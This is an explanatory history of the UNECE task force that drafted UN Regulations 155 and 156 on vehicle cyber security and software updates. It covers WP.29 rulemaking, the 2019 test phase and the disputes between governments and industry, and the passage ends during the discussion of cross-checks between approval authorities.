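# The UNECE Task Force on Cyber Security and Over-the-Air Issues: how UN Regulations 155 and 156 were drafted

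## What was the task force, and why was it set up?

The Task Force on Cyber Security and Over-the-Air Issues (TF-CS/OTA) is a group of government officials, carmakers, parts suppliers and standards bodies that drafted two United Nations regulations for road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 155 on cyber security and UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. It works under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also apply. The group first met in December 2016. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body known as WP.29, adopted both regulations in June 2020, and they entered into force in January 2021. The group then continued as an informal working group, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UNECE's vehicle papers, lists a 37th session in April 2026.

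The task force was set up to address two problems. A car with a wireless connection gives attackers a way in that older cars did not have. Manufacturers can also send new software to a car wirelessly, in what is called an over-the-air (OTA) update, and so change the car after a government has approved it. This second issue is a problem because of how most of these countries approve cars.

### How WP.29 makes rules

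Most of WP.29's rules fall under a treaty called the 1958 Agreement and rely on type approval, an official check before sale. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part, and the approval authority, a government body, verifies that it conforms to a given UN Regulation, often using an outside technical service for the tests. The manufacturer then certifies that every unit it sells is identical to the approved one, a step that over-the-air updates complicate.

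The system's commercial purpose is mutual recognition. UNECE's handbook, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019), explains that a country that applies a regulation through type approval must accept approvals from every other country that does the same. If Germany's authority has approved a steering system and Japan applies the same steering regulation, Japan cannot demand a second test. Countries choose which regulations to apply. At the start of 2019, the Agreement had 56 contracting parties and 149 regulations.

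The United States, Canada, China and India were not among the 56. They belong to a parallel treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which had 38 parties and produces global technical regulations. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both. The 1998 Agreement involves no mutual recognition and prescribes no method of checking compliance, so it also suits a country like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its regulations are harder to adopt, however, because they need consensus and a single party can block them. A party that votes in favour must start its domestic rulemaking procedure, but may still decide not to adopt the rule.

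A UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement takes a longer path with a lower bar at the end:

1. A participant submits a written proposal, and WP.29 puts it on its agenda and assigns it to one of six specialist working parties.
2. The working party, which meets twice a year, drafts the technical text and sends it back.
3. WP.29, which meets three times a year, reviews the draft and passes it to a committee of the Agreement's contracting parties.
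4. The committee adopts it if four-fifths of those present and voting agree.
5. The UN Secretary-General notifies all parties. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object within six months; otherwise it takes effect for every party that has not opted out.

The European Commission negotiates on behalf of all EU members. In early 2019, the EU's 28 members made up half of the Agreement's parties, so a draft that the EU opposed had little chance of reaching a four-fifths majority.

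For urgent or unusually specialised subjects, WP.29 can also set up an informal working group to analyse the problem and propose a text. According to UNECE, WP.29 had traditionally kept such groups to a minimum, but fast-moving technology was making them more necessary. Industry associations and other non-governmental organisations have a consultative role. They supply data, and sometimes whole drafts, but do not vote.

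The task force at first reported to the informal working group on Intelligent Transport Systems and Automated Driving (ITS/AD), which brought its proposals directly to WP.29. Its drafts first came before a regular working party in September 2018, when they went to the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA). WP.29 had created GRVA that year out of its working party on brakes and running gear.

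### The guideline that came first

The ITS/AD group was discussing cyber security a year before the task force existed. Germany's *Cybersecurity and data protection discussion paper* set out focus areas for the group's November 2015 meeting, a list of issues to discuss, and preliminary draft guidelines for connected vehicles and vehicles with automated driving technology. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave a presentation on software security at that meeting. Germany followed with a working paper in February 2016, and France submitted its views on what cyber security would mean for type approval.

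The text then went through several rounds of comment. At its session of 22 June 2016, the group had before it a revised draft and criticism from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, and FIA, the federation of motoring clubs. Each received a written reply. The UK sent comments in September. Germany and Japan's *Revised draft guideline on cyber security and data protection* (2016) followed in November, and OICA, the UK and FIA all responded again. On 16 November 2016 the group settled on a text that GlobalAutoRegs' *Working items* (2016) lists as the chairman's compromise "as agreed".

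The EU then decided to support adding the guideline to WP.29's resolution on vehicle construction, provided that this did not hinder the EU's own work on connected and automated driving. At WP.29's 171st session, in March 2017, the British co-chair of the ITS/AD group presented the text, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2017/46. WP.29 adopted it without objections or abstentions, according to the session report filed with UNECE's *Proposal for draft guidelines on cyber security and data protection* (2017).

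That August, François Guichard, the UNECE official responsible for automated driving, summarised the guideline in *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System* (Guichard, 2017). The guideline contained definitions, data protection requirements and security requirements. The data protection requirements covered the right to privacy and the principles of privacy "by design" and "by default". The security requirements were meant to prevent fraudulent manipulation of the vehicle, detect a cyber-attack and inform the driver, and keep software updates secure. Independent authorised auditors were to be able to verify all this.

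Yet no carmaker had to submit to such an audit. WP.29 placed the guideline in an annex to UNECE's *Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles* (R.E.3), which has no approval procedure and only recommends that governments align their domestic law with it as far as possible. An approval authority could not refuse a car for falling short of the guideline, and a government that ignored it broke no obligation. The guideline did carry some weight as a reference. In September 2017 the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Data Protection in Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2017), which was also not binding, affirmed the guideline's privacy provisions.

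The only evidence that the Jeep hack of July 2015 prompted the work is its timing. Two researchers took remote control of a moving Jeep Cherokee in the United States, and Germany's paper was on the agenda a few months later. When Guichard argued for immediate action, he named WannaCry rather than the Jeep hack, and asked his audience to imagine it hitting the transport system. That ransomware outbreak happened in May 2017, after the task force had begun work, so it cannot explain why the task force was set up. Guichard also mentioned that advocacy groups had brought cases of malicious or fraudulent activity to WP.29.

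### The launch

At the session where ITS/AD settled the guideline, it also received a paper on how type approval relates to over-the-air updates made after a vehicle is sold. The task force resulted from that meeting and covered cyber security, data protection and software updates.

Sources differ on when the task force was founded. Guichard wrote that WP.29 initiated it in November 2016. Shields (2017), in *Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues*, recorded that the first session took place on 21 December 2016. Handley, the group's British co-chair, described it as "initiated January 2017" in *Cyber Security and the work of a UNECE task force*, but ITU's abstract of the same talk gives December 2016 as the formation date.

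The first two dates are easy to reconcile. The decision came in November, invitations went out on 7 December, and the members met two weeks later. January is harder to explain, because the group held no session that month; the second was on 1 February. However, the draft minutes of the first session and a new revision of the terms of reference are both dated 23 January. Handley was probably counting from when the work got going. December 2016 is the better date for the group's start, and November is when the decision to create it was made.

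### The mandate

Handley (2017) explained the need for the group in *Cyber security for automotive*, presented to a conference in March 2017. He said cyber security was new to carmakers, who still had to build the organisation to deal with it. Cars take years to develop and stay on the road for many more, and risks also come from suppliers and from devices that other companies add after sale. There was no regulatory framework setting out what manufacturers should do, and the standards bodies were only at the stage of initial guidance. Handley wanted agreement on something quickly and thought standards might help, but warned that the field was moving fast.

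Guichard compared software updates on a phone and a car. A smartphone bought in 2012 had received about 30 updates by August 2016, when its maker stopped supporting it. The car had received one update, could receive at most one every 30,000 km, and was still under guarantee in 2017. Its electronics had to last for around 15 years. If cars were updated anywhere near as often as the phone, authorities would need a way to tell whether a car already on the road still matched its approval.

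The task force therefore had to define requirements for dealing with cyber threats and for managing software updates that affect safety approvals, along with guidance on how to meet them. It also had to examine how over-the-air updates would affect the type approval system as a whole. Handley described the method for security as reviewing existing and emerging standards, practices, directives and regulations, judging which suited the car industry, and working out what evidence a manufacturer would need to demonstrate compliance.

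In March 2017 Handley expected to deliver the task force's output to WP.29 in 2018, and said it could still become either a regulation or a resolution. The choice mattered because a second resolution, like the guideline, would not have bound carmakers. The papers for the February 2017 session included a template for a "mutual resolution", a non-binding type of WP.29 document that serves both the 1958 and 1998 Agreements.

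The terms of reference took at least three sessions to settle. OICA, a manufacturers' association, and China, which was outside the 1958 Agreement, both commented on them before the group first met. China's proposals concerned the group's scope and objectives. The group issued an amended version on 29 December, and Japan revised it in January. A further version followed the session of 1 February, and the text was up for discussion again at the third session in mid-February. GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Cybersecurity and Software Updates* gives only titles and dates for the OICA and Japanese papers, so it doesn't show whose proposals were adopted.

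The first session also had British draft principles for cyber security to consider, and an initial list of threats followed in February.

### Chairs, secretary and members

Darren Handley of the UK Department for Transport and Tetsuya Niikuni of Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory co-chaired the task force. Handley holds a doctorate in chemistry and had worked in transport security before he took on the cyber security of connected and automated vehicles at the start of 2016. The secretary was Jens Schenkenberger, whom Shields listed under Germany.

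By August 2017 the participants came from 16 countries and the European Commission:

| | Participants in August 2017 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK, and the European Commission |
| Elsewhere | Australia, China, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, the United States |
| Industry and road users | OICA; CLEPA (European parts suppliers); IRU (road transport operators); FIA (motoring clubs) |
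| Inspection and standards | CITA (vehicle inspection bodies); ISO and SAE (engineering standards); ITU (the UN telecommunications agency) |

The task force met roughly every two months, including in The Hague and Tokyo that year. China and the United States took part, although neither applies the 1958 Agreement, under which any new UN Regulation would fall.

OICA, the carmakers' association, provided the task force's secretary. The report of GRVA's second session, in early 2019, filed with UNECE's *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018), refers to "the expert from OICA, Secretary of the Task Force" without giving a name. OICA had also hosted the third session at its Paris offices. The carmakers had no vote, and governments held the chair, but the secretary of a drafting group usually handles its papers and minutes, which brings influence over wording. At the same GRVA session,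 FIA complained that the draft did not reflect its position on requirements for a vehicle's whole lifetime, and OICA questioned whether such requirements fell within the 1958 Agreement at all. The OICA expert, as secretary, then agreed to write the paper on the task force's difficulty with the issue, although OICA had taken a side in the dispute. Governments could read and contest the paper, so this does not prove that industry had captured the task force, but OICA clearly had a larger role than that of one consultant among many.

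The United States joined the British and Japanese co-chairs later, probably between late 2019 and early 2021. GRVA reports up to September 2019 mention only the British and Japanese co-chairs, but *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) lists the UK, Japan and the USA as chairs. In September 2019 the American expert asked for a version of the technical requirements that could be used under the 1998 Agreement, and GRVA told the task force to prepare one. That December the task force sent out directions to the US Department of Transportation in Washington for its 17th session. Appointing an American co-chair would fit with the new task, but the exact date and reason are uncertain.

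## How did the task force turn principles into requirements?

The task force started from two British papers. The first was a set of draft principles on connected and automated vehicles from its first session. A revised set (TFCS-03-07/Rev.1) followed in February 2017, and Handley said Britain would have its own principles ready that April. The second was the UK Department for Transport's "initial list of possible cybersecurity risks and threats" (TFCS-03-06), which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 6 February.

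In a 2018 talk, Handley described principles as outcome-based objectives that organisations "should look to achieve". Such objectives are of little use to an approval authority, because any manufacturer can claim to be pursuing them. The authority can more easily check how a manufacturer has dealt with a threat, by asking what it has done and then testing the car.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2018

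By late August 2017, Shields reported, the task force had finished identifying the main threats and had started on 18 mitigations, or countermeasures. It worked from an extended version of a standard computer security scheme covering confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). The group could also draw on its February papers, which included guidance from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and a good-practice report on smart cars from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

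Shields expected the first results in December 2017, as a guideline. The cyber security draft had reached its third version by 6 October, but the group changed its format and numbering after the ninth session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Recommendation on Cyber Security (v0.2)* (2017) is dated 28 November. By 25 January 2018 there were two papers, one on cyber security and one on software updates. The subjects overlap, since an attacker can use the update process to get into a car. They were probably split because an authority has to judge how well a manufacturer handles risk for cyber security, while for updates it has to know whether a car on the road still matches its approval.

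The group had also moved on from a guideline to regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Task Force on Cybersecurity and Software Updates* (2018) lists draft texts for the February 2018 session in Washington to introduce one regulation on cyber security and another on software updates. The cyber security paper had the threats in Annex 1, the mitigations in Annex 2 and the draft regulation in Annex 5.

GlobalAutoRegs lists seven more versions of the cyber security paper between 9 and 27 April, along with comments on both papers. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, submitted a paper titled "Cyber Security Management System for vehicles", a term now central to UN Regulation No. 155 (R155). OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and suppliers, commented jointly on the draft software regulation and contributed a case study on vehicle approval. Germany's approval authority, KBA, which would have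 to apply the rules, commented on the software paper.

In September 2018 the Japanese co-chair presented both recommendations to GRVA at its first session. He called the approaches innovative and said they would probably need some verification before adoption, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* (2018). GRVA asked the task force to plan a verification programme, which became the 2019 test phase.

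### Judgement instead of fixed technical rules

The task force did not think cyber security could be regulated like braking, where a regulation can set a stopping distance and a track test can show whether a car meets it. Handley told his 2018 audience that the cyber security regulation "would be based on a subjective assessment by an authority". The manufacturer would explain how someone might attack the vehicle's systems and what it had done to protect them, and the authority would decide whether that was good enough.

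The main argument for this approach is that attack methods change faster than WP.29 can amend a regulation. Handley had warned in 2017 that the group "must be agile". If WP.29 had written a particular encryption algorithm into the rules, manufacturers might have had to keep using it after researchers had broken it. R155 instead lists outdated algorithms as a vulnerability, and requires manufacturers to follow consensus standards for cryptography or justify doing something else. The British co-chair defended the approach at GRVA's third session, in June 2019. He said the group was not trying to specify technical solutions, list every risk or prevent every incident, and described its work as a "systems-based approach to security management".

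At the same session, the European Commission's expert stressed the need for pass/fail criteria, including for audits, because of mutual recognition. If one authority is easy to satisfy, a manufacturer can get approval there and sell in every other country that applies R155.

The two positions are partly compatible, because WP.29 could set criteria for a good audit without telling anyone which technology to use. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) partly does this. It requires an authority to upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a secure UNECE database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authority cannot accommodate their comments, GRVA has to agree on a common interpretation, which every authority must follow. This procedure reveals differences between authorities and provides a way to resolve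 them, but each authority still sets its own initial minimum. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) has no such procedure.

### What R155 requires

R155 has two stages: an authority first assesses the manufacturer, and then each type of vehicle.

In the first stage, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), meaning its processes for handling cyber risk. It submits documents describing the system and a signed declaration that the processes are in place and will remain so. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not.

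In 2018 Handley had described an approval of processes for supporting vehicles after production. The final CSMS requirement is much wider. It covers development, production and a post-production phase that ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. The manufacturer has to show that it has processes for:

- identifying, assessing and treating risks, and keeping the risk assessment current
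- testing the security of its vehicles
- monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including through data and logs from cars already on the road
- responding to threats "within a reasonable timeframe", for which R155 gives no number of days
- managing its dependence on suppliers and service providers

At the second stage, the manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, covering how those elements interact with each other and with outside systems. It must then add proportionate protections and test them before approval. The vehicle needs measures to detect and prevent attacks, and to preserve data for investigating them. If the manufacturer provides a dedicated environment for aftermarket software, it must secure that too.

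The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The tests cover a sample of these measures and concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a listed threat, left an identified risk without protection, tested too little or supplied too little information.

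R155 made an allowance for vehicle types already in development. It applied to car, truck and trailer types first approved before July 2024. If a manufacturer could show that it had been impossible to develop such a type under a cyber security management system (CSMS), it only had to demonstrate that it had adequately considered cyber security during development.

After approval, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring at least once a year, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can order the manufacturer to fix a weakness, and can withdraw the CSMS certificate if the report or the response is inadequate. A manufacturer that loses the certificate can also lose its vehicle approvals.

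### From a threat to the evidence

The threat list that began as a British paper is now Part A of R155's Annex 5. It contains 30 broad threats and vulnerabilities in seven groups, from attacks on a manufacturer's servers to tampering with sensors, and breaks most of them down into specific examples. Parts B and C match the examples to 23 mitigations, up from the 18 that the task force was developing in August 2017. The numbering skips threat 14 and mitigation 17, and the examples under number 30 appear only in a table of mitigations, probably because the drafters deleted or moved entries.

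In Handley's 2018 outline, the threats and mitigations were in the guidance part of the paper. In R155 they are binding, with some room for judgement. A manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A and apply every listed mitigation that is relevant to the risks it finds. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

In threat 12.1, for example, an attacker compromises the over-the-air update process, perhaps by fabricating the firmware for a brake controller. The matching mitigation, M16, is "Secure software update procedures shall be employed", but it does not specify how. A manufacturer might digitally sign each update with a secret key and have the car install only software with a valid signature. It would then have to deal with threat 12.4, the compromise of those keys, for which the mitigation is secure key storage.

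The manufacturer would also have to consider threat 6.3, a replay attack that downgrades a control unit's software. The listed mitigation is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. But an old update from the manufacturer is authentic and intact, so a signature check alone would accept it, along with any security hole it contained. The manufacturer would probably need to add a check on the version number, and the duty to find another mitigation can cover this kind of gap.

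The application form in Annex 1 asks for evidence at each step. For threat 12.1, the manufacturer would need to provide:

| What the form asks for | What a manufacturer might show for a forged update |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the risk assessment | A high rating, because a forged update could affect the brakes |
| Mitigations and how they address the risks | The design of the signature check and key storage |
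| Tests and their outcome | Attempts to install unsigned, altered and outdated software, all of which the car rejected |
| Treatment of the supply chain | How the brake supplier protects the software before handing it over |

The authority could then repeat some of these tests on a car. The right-hand column is only an example, and another manufacturer could meet the same requirement with a different design.

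### Why an update can undo an approval

Even a secure update can cause a problem for type approval. The authority approved the car with particular software, and the test results apply to that software. If an update later changes how the car steers, those results may no longer hold, and the updated cars no longer match the approved type.

Most of R156 is about finding out when this happens. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system. *UN Regulation No. 156* lists three things to consider: whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval. Switching on a function that was in the car but disabled at approval counts as a change. A new radio menu would normally need no new approval, but the manufacturer must still record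 the update and its assessment.

The manufacturer makes this assessment through its software update management system (SUMS), which an authority certifies for up to three years, much as it does a CSMS. The manufacturer must also be able to identify which cars should receive an update, check that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and trace its effects on other systems. It records each update's purpose, the systems affected, the verification, and whether it sought approval. The authority relies heavily on the manufacturer to sort its own updates, but can check the sorting afterwards through these records. An expired SUMS certificate does not invalidate existing vehicle approvals, so letting it lapse has milder consequences than under R155.

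R156 also sets requirements for the car itself. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it, including any recovery. The user must be able to find out beforehand what the update changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it worked. If installing the update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation.

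### RXSWIN and a steering update

An inspector cannot tell from the outside which software a car has, so the task force devised the RXSWIN, or "RX Software Identification Number", in which X stands for the number of a UN Regulation. Steering falls under UN Regulation No. 79, so its identifier is R79SWIN. A car can have several of these identifiers, one for each relevant regulation.

OICA had brought a steering example to the task force in February 2017 (TFCS-03-13). It concerned automatically commanded steering functions, in which the car's electronics do some of the steering. Zastrow, who chaired OICA's technical committee, worked through a steering update under the finished regulation in 2021. His car starts with R79SWIN 0023 and steering approval 00322, extension 00. If the update added an automated lane change, the process would run as follows:

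1. The manufacturer assesses the new software and finds that it affects compliance with the steering regulation.
2. It submits a new information document to the approval authority, with the identifier R79SWIN 0024.
3. The authority checks the change and extends the approval, from extension 00 to extension 01.
4. The manufacturer notifies the approval authorities that R79SWIN 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road.
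5. It can then tell owners about the update, and the car installs it through a secured process. Where necessary, the registration certificate changes too.
6. At the next periodic inspection, the inspector can check whether the car's software is authorised.

The RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. If the manufacturer fixes a minor bug in the steering software without affecting the approval, the car keeps R79SWIN 0023, although its software version is new. The RXSWIN therefore identifies the approval, not the exact code. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each RXSWIN, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration. It must be able to give authorities access to this register.

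Manufacturers can store RXSWINs in the car, or they can declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals and update the declaration with every change. Either way, an inspector must be able to read the RXSWIN or the software version electronically, at least through the car's standard diagnostic port.

The extended approval did not settle whether owners could legally install the update. In 2021 Zastrow still listed national registration laws as an open point, because those laws had to permit changes that affected the approval of cars already on the road.

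### The generic annex and the separate regulation

The steering example works only if the steering regulation itself provides for an R79SWIN. In 2018 the task force proposed a generic annex, a standard text on software identification that WP.29 could add to each relevant regulation. When the Japanese co-chair described the recommendations to GRVA that September, he mentioned this annex and a draft regulation on cyber security, but no separate regulation on software updates.

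R156 was developed alongside the annex, not as a later replacement for it. The task force had a "Draft UN Regulation on update processes" (TFCS-12-19) by 26 April 2018. The formal proposal of that November, GlobalAutoRegs' *Recommendation on Software Updates* (2018), included both a new regulation and the RXSWIN. It made sense to have both because a manufacturer's process for managing updates is much the same for brakes and steering, so one certificate can cover it, while the software relevant to approval differs from one regulation to the next.

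In December 2019 the proposals became two separate documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists them as GRVA/2020/4, for the new regulation, and GRVA/2020/5, for the RXSWIN amendments to existing regulations. WP.29 adopted the new regulation as R156 in June 2020. The RXSWIN text for other regulations went to the same session as an addition to the non-binding Consolidated Resolution (R.E.3), where it could serve only as a template until WP.29 wrote it into a particular regulation. This is probably why the RXSWIN rules in R156 apply only "where a vehicle type uses RXSWIN".

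WP.29 adopted an update to those rules in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* shows that the group was still revising RXSWIN provisions for several other regulations in 2026, including those on braking and steering. OICA had presented its steering example in 2017.

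## What did governments and industry dispute, and how was it settled?

The drafts that GRVA received in September 2018 took another 21 months to become regulations. Authorities and manufacturers spent much of 2019 testing them, while carmakers, parts distributors and motoring clubs argued over what they should cover. The hardest dispute, in early 2020, was mainly between governments, over how far one country's approval authority should be able to check another's work.

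### The 2019 test phase

GRVA wanted a trial because the drafts relied so heavily on judgement that two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Test Phase Coordination (TFCS-TPCM)*, the aim was to find improvements that would make the requirements clear and the outcomes objective and comparable.

At GRVA's second session, in January and February 2019, Japan's expert asked for both drafts to be adopted immediately, arguing that vehicle safety required them. The task force's Japanese co-chair presented the plan for the test phase at the same session, but did so on behalf of the task force and at GRVA's request, whereas the call for early adoption was the Japanese government's position. GRVA kept both drafts under review and told the task force to go ahead with the test.

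The work began that February with two draft documents interpreting the requirements, one for each regulation. Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and CLEPA sent comments over the following months. In June the British co-chair told GRVA that the manufacturers taking part represented 70% of global sales, and the expert from AVERE, the European electric vehicle association, confirmed that North American companies were among them. The 70% figure does not measure how many vehicles or processes the manufacturers put through the test.

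Participants compared their experiences in Leiden on 17 and 18 July. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Test Phase Coordination* lists separate reports on each regulation from Japan, and from the Netherlands and its vehicle authority, RDW. Germany and its approval authority, KBA, reported on both regulations together. OICA and CLEPA submitted a joint paper, and South Korea sent comments. The UK Department for Transport later summarised the exercise in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Outcomes of TFCS round-robin validation testing* (2019). In a round-robin test, several assessors apply the same procedure so they can compare results.

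According to the session report filed with UNECE's proposal, the British co-chair told GRVA in September 2019 that the outcome of the test was positive and that the draft cyber security regulation "worked and provided value". He was presenting the work of the group that wrote the draft, but OICA, which had several complaints about the text by then, agreed that the test had generally confirmed that the draft was applicable.

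The test led to both guidance and changes to the drafts. Spain had argued in June that the results should produce amendments, not interpretation documents. The co-chair planned to put the lessons into an interpretation document, but the task force had already added some participants' suggestions to a May 2019 draft of the cyber security recommendation. In November, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission gave the group a table of comments from the trials.

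In September 2019, two carmakers, General Motors and Tesla, and two approval authorities, KBA and RDW, made an unusual joint proposal on the software update draft. They also submitted a paper on the goals of the RXSWIN and how to implement it. Japan had proposed wording in August for vehicles without an RXSWIN. R156 now lets manufacturers declare their software versions instead of using an RXSWIN. This option probably originated in these discussions.

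### Support after production ends

FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, wanted requirements that applied throughout a vehicle's life. OICA questioned whether the 1958 Agreement allowed this. The UNECE secretariat replied that it knew of nothing limiting the Agreement to the performance of new vehicles, and it cited precedents. UN Regulation No. 83 on emissions, for example, includes durability and in-use requirements, and No. 90 covers replacement brake parts.

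This weakened OICA's legal argument, but the practical problem remained. A model that goes out of production in 2030 may still be on the road in 2045, when its suppliers no longer make the chips and the mobile network it relied on has closed. ITU pointed to the shutdown of GSM, an older mobile phone standard, and suggested linking the duty to support a vehicle to the life of its communication system.

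Germany and Spain pressed the lifetime issue in June 2019. Spain worried that owners had no guarantee over a vehicle's whole life cycle, and proposed looking at how other industries handled this. The British co-chair replied that the task force had not reached consensus on how long support should last, so existing national rules would apply. In September FIA proposed that a vehicle's lifetime include the period between deregistration and scrapping. GRVA passed FIA's paper to the task force without reaching a conclusion.

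The final text is closer to FIA's position than to OICA's, because the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS) must cover a model until the last vehicle of that model is off the road. But R155 sets no minimum number of years for security updates, and its requirement to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" gives the owner of a 14-year-old car little to rely on.

GRVA-25-48, a request for guidance submitted to GRVA, raises OICA's question again. It asks what legal basis UN Regulations have for duties after production ends, and which authority such duties address. R155 is one of its examples.

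### Access for independent repairers and parts makers

FIGIEFA, which represents independent distributors of vehicle parts, feared that carmakers could cite cyber security to lock out competitors. A garage needs to read a car's fault codes, and a replacement part may need to communicate with the car's other electronics. The manufacturer can block both on the grounds that this protects the car against attackers.

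In June 2019 FIGIEFA proposed that approval authorities, as neutral bodies, should decide which companies were "authorized parties". Manufacturers would then have to share data, functions and resources inside the vehicle with those companies. OICA replied that access rights were not a cyber security matter and belonged in a separate regulation. France did not want the regulation to freeze the repair market, but saw safety and security risks in the access FIGIEFA proposed. Sweden agreed that GRVA needed to find a balance.

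By September FIGIEFA had support from CITA (vehicle inspection bodies), the FIA Foundation and the trade associations EGEA and ETRMA. The Commission called for vigilance about access to vehicle data. None of this created a duty to share anything. FIGIEFA then made a more modest request, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 12 February 2020, for a clause to protect other laws on replacement parts. GRVA accepted corrected wording in March. FIGIEFA also proposed that carmakers give security specifications to authorised parts makers, and GRVA sent that proposal to the task force for possible use in the interpretation document.

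R155 is therefore "without prejudice" to laws on access to vehicles and their data, and to laws on replacement parts. A carmaker cannot cite R155 to override a national law that gives independent garages access to fault codes, but R155 does not itself give garages that access. OICA largely got the separation it wanted, while FIGIEFA could still seek access through other legislation.

### Motorcycles, farm vehicles and suppliers

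IMMA, the motorcycle manufacturers' association, asked GRVA in early 2019 to exclude Category L, which covers motorcycles and other light vehicles with two, three or four wheels. It submitted further proposals that May and September, and in January 2020 it suggested wording for the light four-wheelers, L6 and L7. The version of R155 that WP.29 adopted covered L6 and L7 vehicles only if they had automated driving at level 3 or above, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech reported at the time. At level 3 the vehicle drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over.

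IMMA's success was temporary, as R155 has covered all of Category L since January 2025, with transitional terms for types first approved before July 2029. The regulation becomes mandatory for these vehicles in the EU on 11 December 2027, according to a regulatory news item, IGARR's *EU* (2025).

In February 2020, GRVA had still not settled whether to include farm vehicles. It left tractors, agricultural trailers and towed equipment in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegates have not agreed. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, proposed amendments to both drafts on 2 March. R155 does not include farm vehicles, but R156 does, as VCA, the UK approval authority, confirms in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In September 2024, GRVA was still willing to discuss adding them to R155.

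CLEPA told GRVA in June 2019 that parts suppliers would have a role in cyber security and asked for provisions covering it. Suppliers write much of a car's software, so the vehicle manufacturer often cannot assess a component without their help. Yet under R155 only the manufacturer can apply for an approval or a CSMS certificate, and it must manage the risks from its suppliers and collect the evidence. If some of the evidence is a trade secret, the supplier must make enough of it available for the authority's checks, and the information stays confidential.

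This arrangement keeps one company responsible for the whole car. But a supplier that sells the same brake controller to six carmakers cannot get one R155 approval to show them all, so it might have to answer six different sets of questions.

Many of CLEPA's members sell to both carmakers and independent garages, so they can have interests on both sides of the aftermarket dispute. According to GlobalAutoRegs, CLEPA co-wrote a set of amendments to the cyber security draft with FIGIEFA and others in August 2019. By February 2020 it was submitting comments jointly with OICA.

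### Existing vehicle designs and reporting

Carmakers use the same electronic architecture (the layout of control units and the networks between them) for years and across several models. If a control unit has no secure place to store a cryptographic key, the manufacturer may have to replace the hardware to add one. OICA raised this problem in August 2019 and drafted two versions of the regulation, a "00 series" (UNECE's label for the original version of a regulation) and a "01 series" (the first major revision). OICA probably wanted existing designs to meet an easier version first and the full requirements later.

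In December 2019 the task force had one proposal for a new regulation (GRVA/2020/2) and another for its 01 series (GRVA/2020/3). By GRVA's February session the first was no longer under consideration and delegates were working from the second. OICA complained that the text took too little account of existing architectures and asked for transitional provisions. It proposed wording in March, and Germany offered an alternative.

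Carmakers got two concessions for cars, trucks and trailers first approved before 1 July 2024. One was the allowance for types that could not have been developed under a CSMS. The other lets a manufacturer use another appropriate measure if a countermeasure listed in Annex 5 is not technically feasible, but the manufacturer must give the authority its assessment of why it is not.

The concessions also cover later extensions of the same approvals, so a manufacturer that won approval in June 2024 can keep updating that design on the easier terms. WP.29 clarified this in a 2022 supplement on extensions that manufacturers apply for after the cut-off date.

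OICA had less success with its other objections. It called the reporting provisions excessive, but the annual reporting duty stayed in. OICA and CLEPA also wanted to delete the reference to Part C of Annex 5, which lists countermeasures outside the vehicle, such as security for the manufacturer's servers. The reference is still in UNECE's current text. These countermeasures matter because an attacker who controls the server that sends updates might reach thousands of connected cars.

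### Should authorities check one another?

The Commission had already asked for pass/fail criteria in 2019. Setting standards for assessors was another way to guard against lenient authorities. RDW proposed requirements for technical services in November 2019, and the Netherlands followed with another paper in January 2020.

Germany and the Commission wanted more than that, and their proposal of 20 January 2020 led to draft paragraphs 5.3.1 to 5.3.3. These would have let approval authorities cross-check one another's certification of management systems. The task force sent its text to GRVA with these paragraphs in square brackets.

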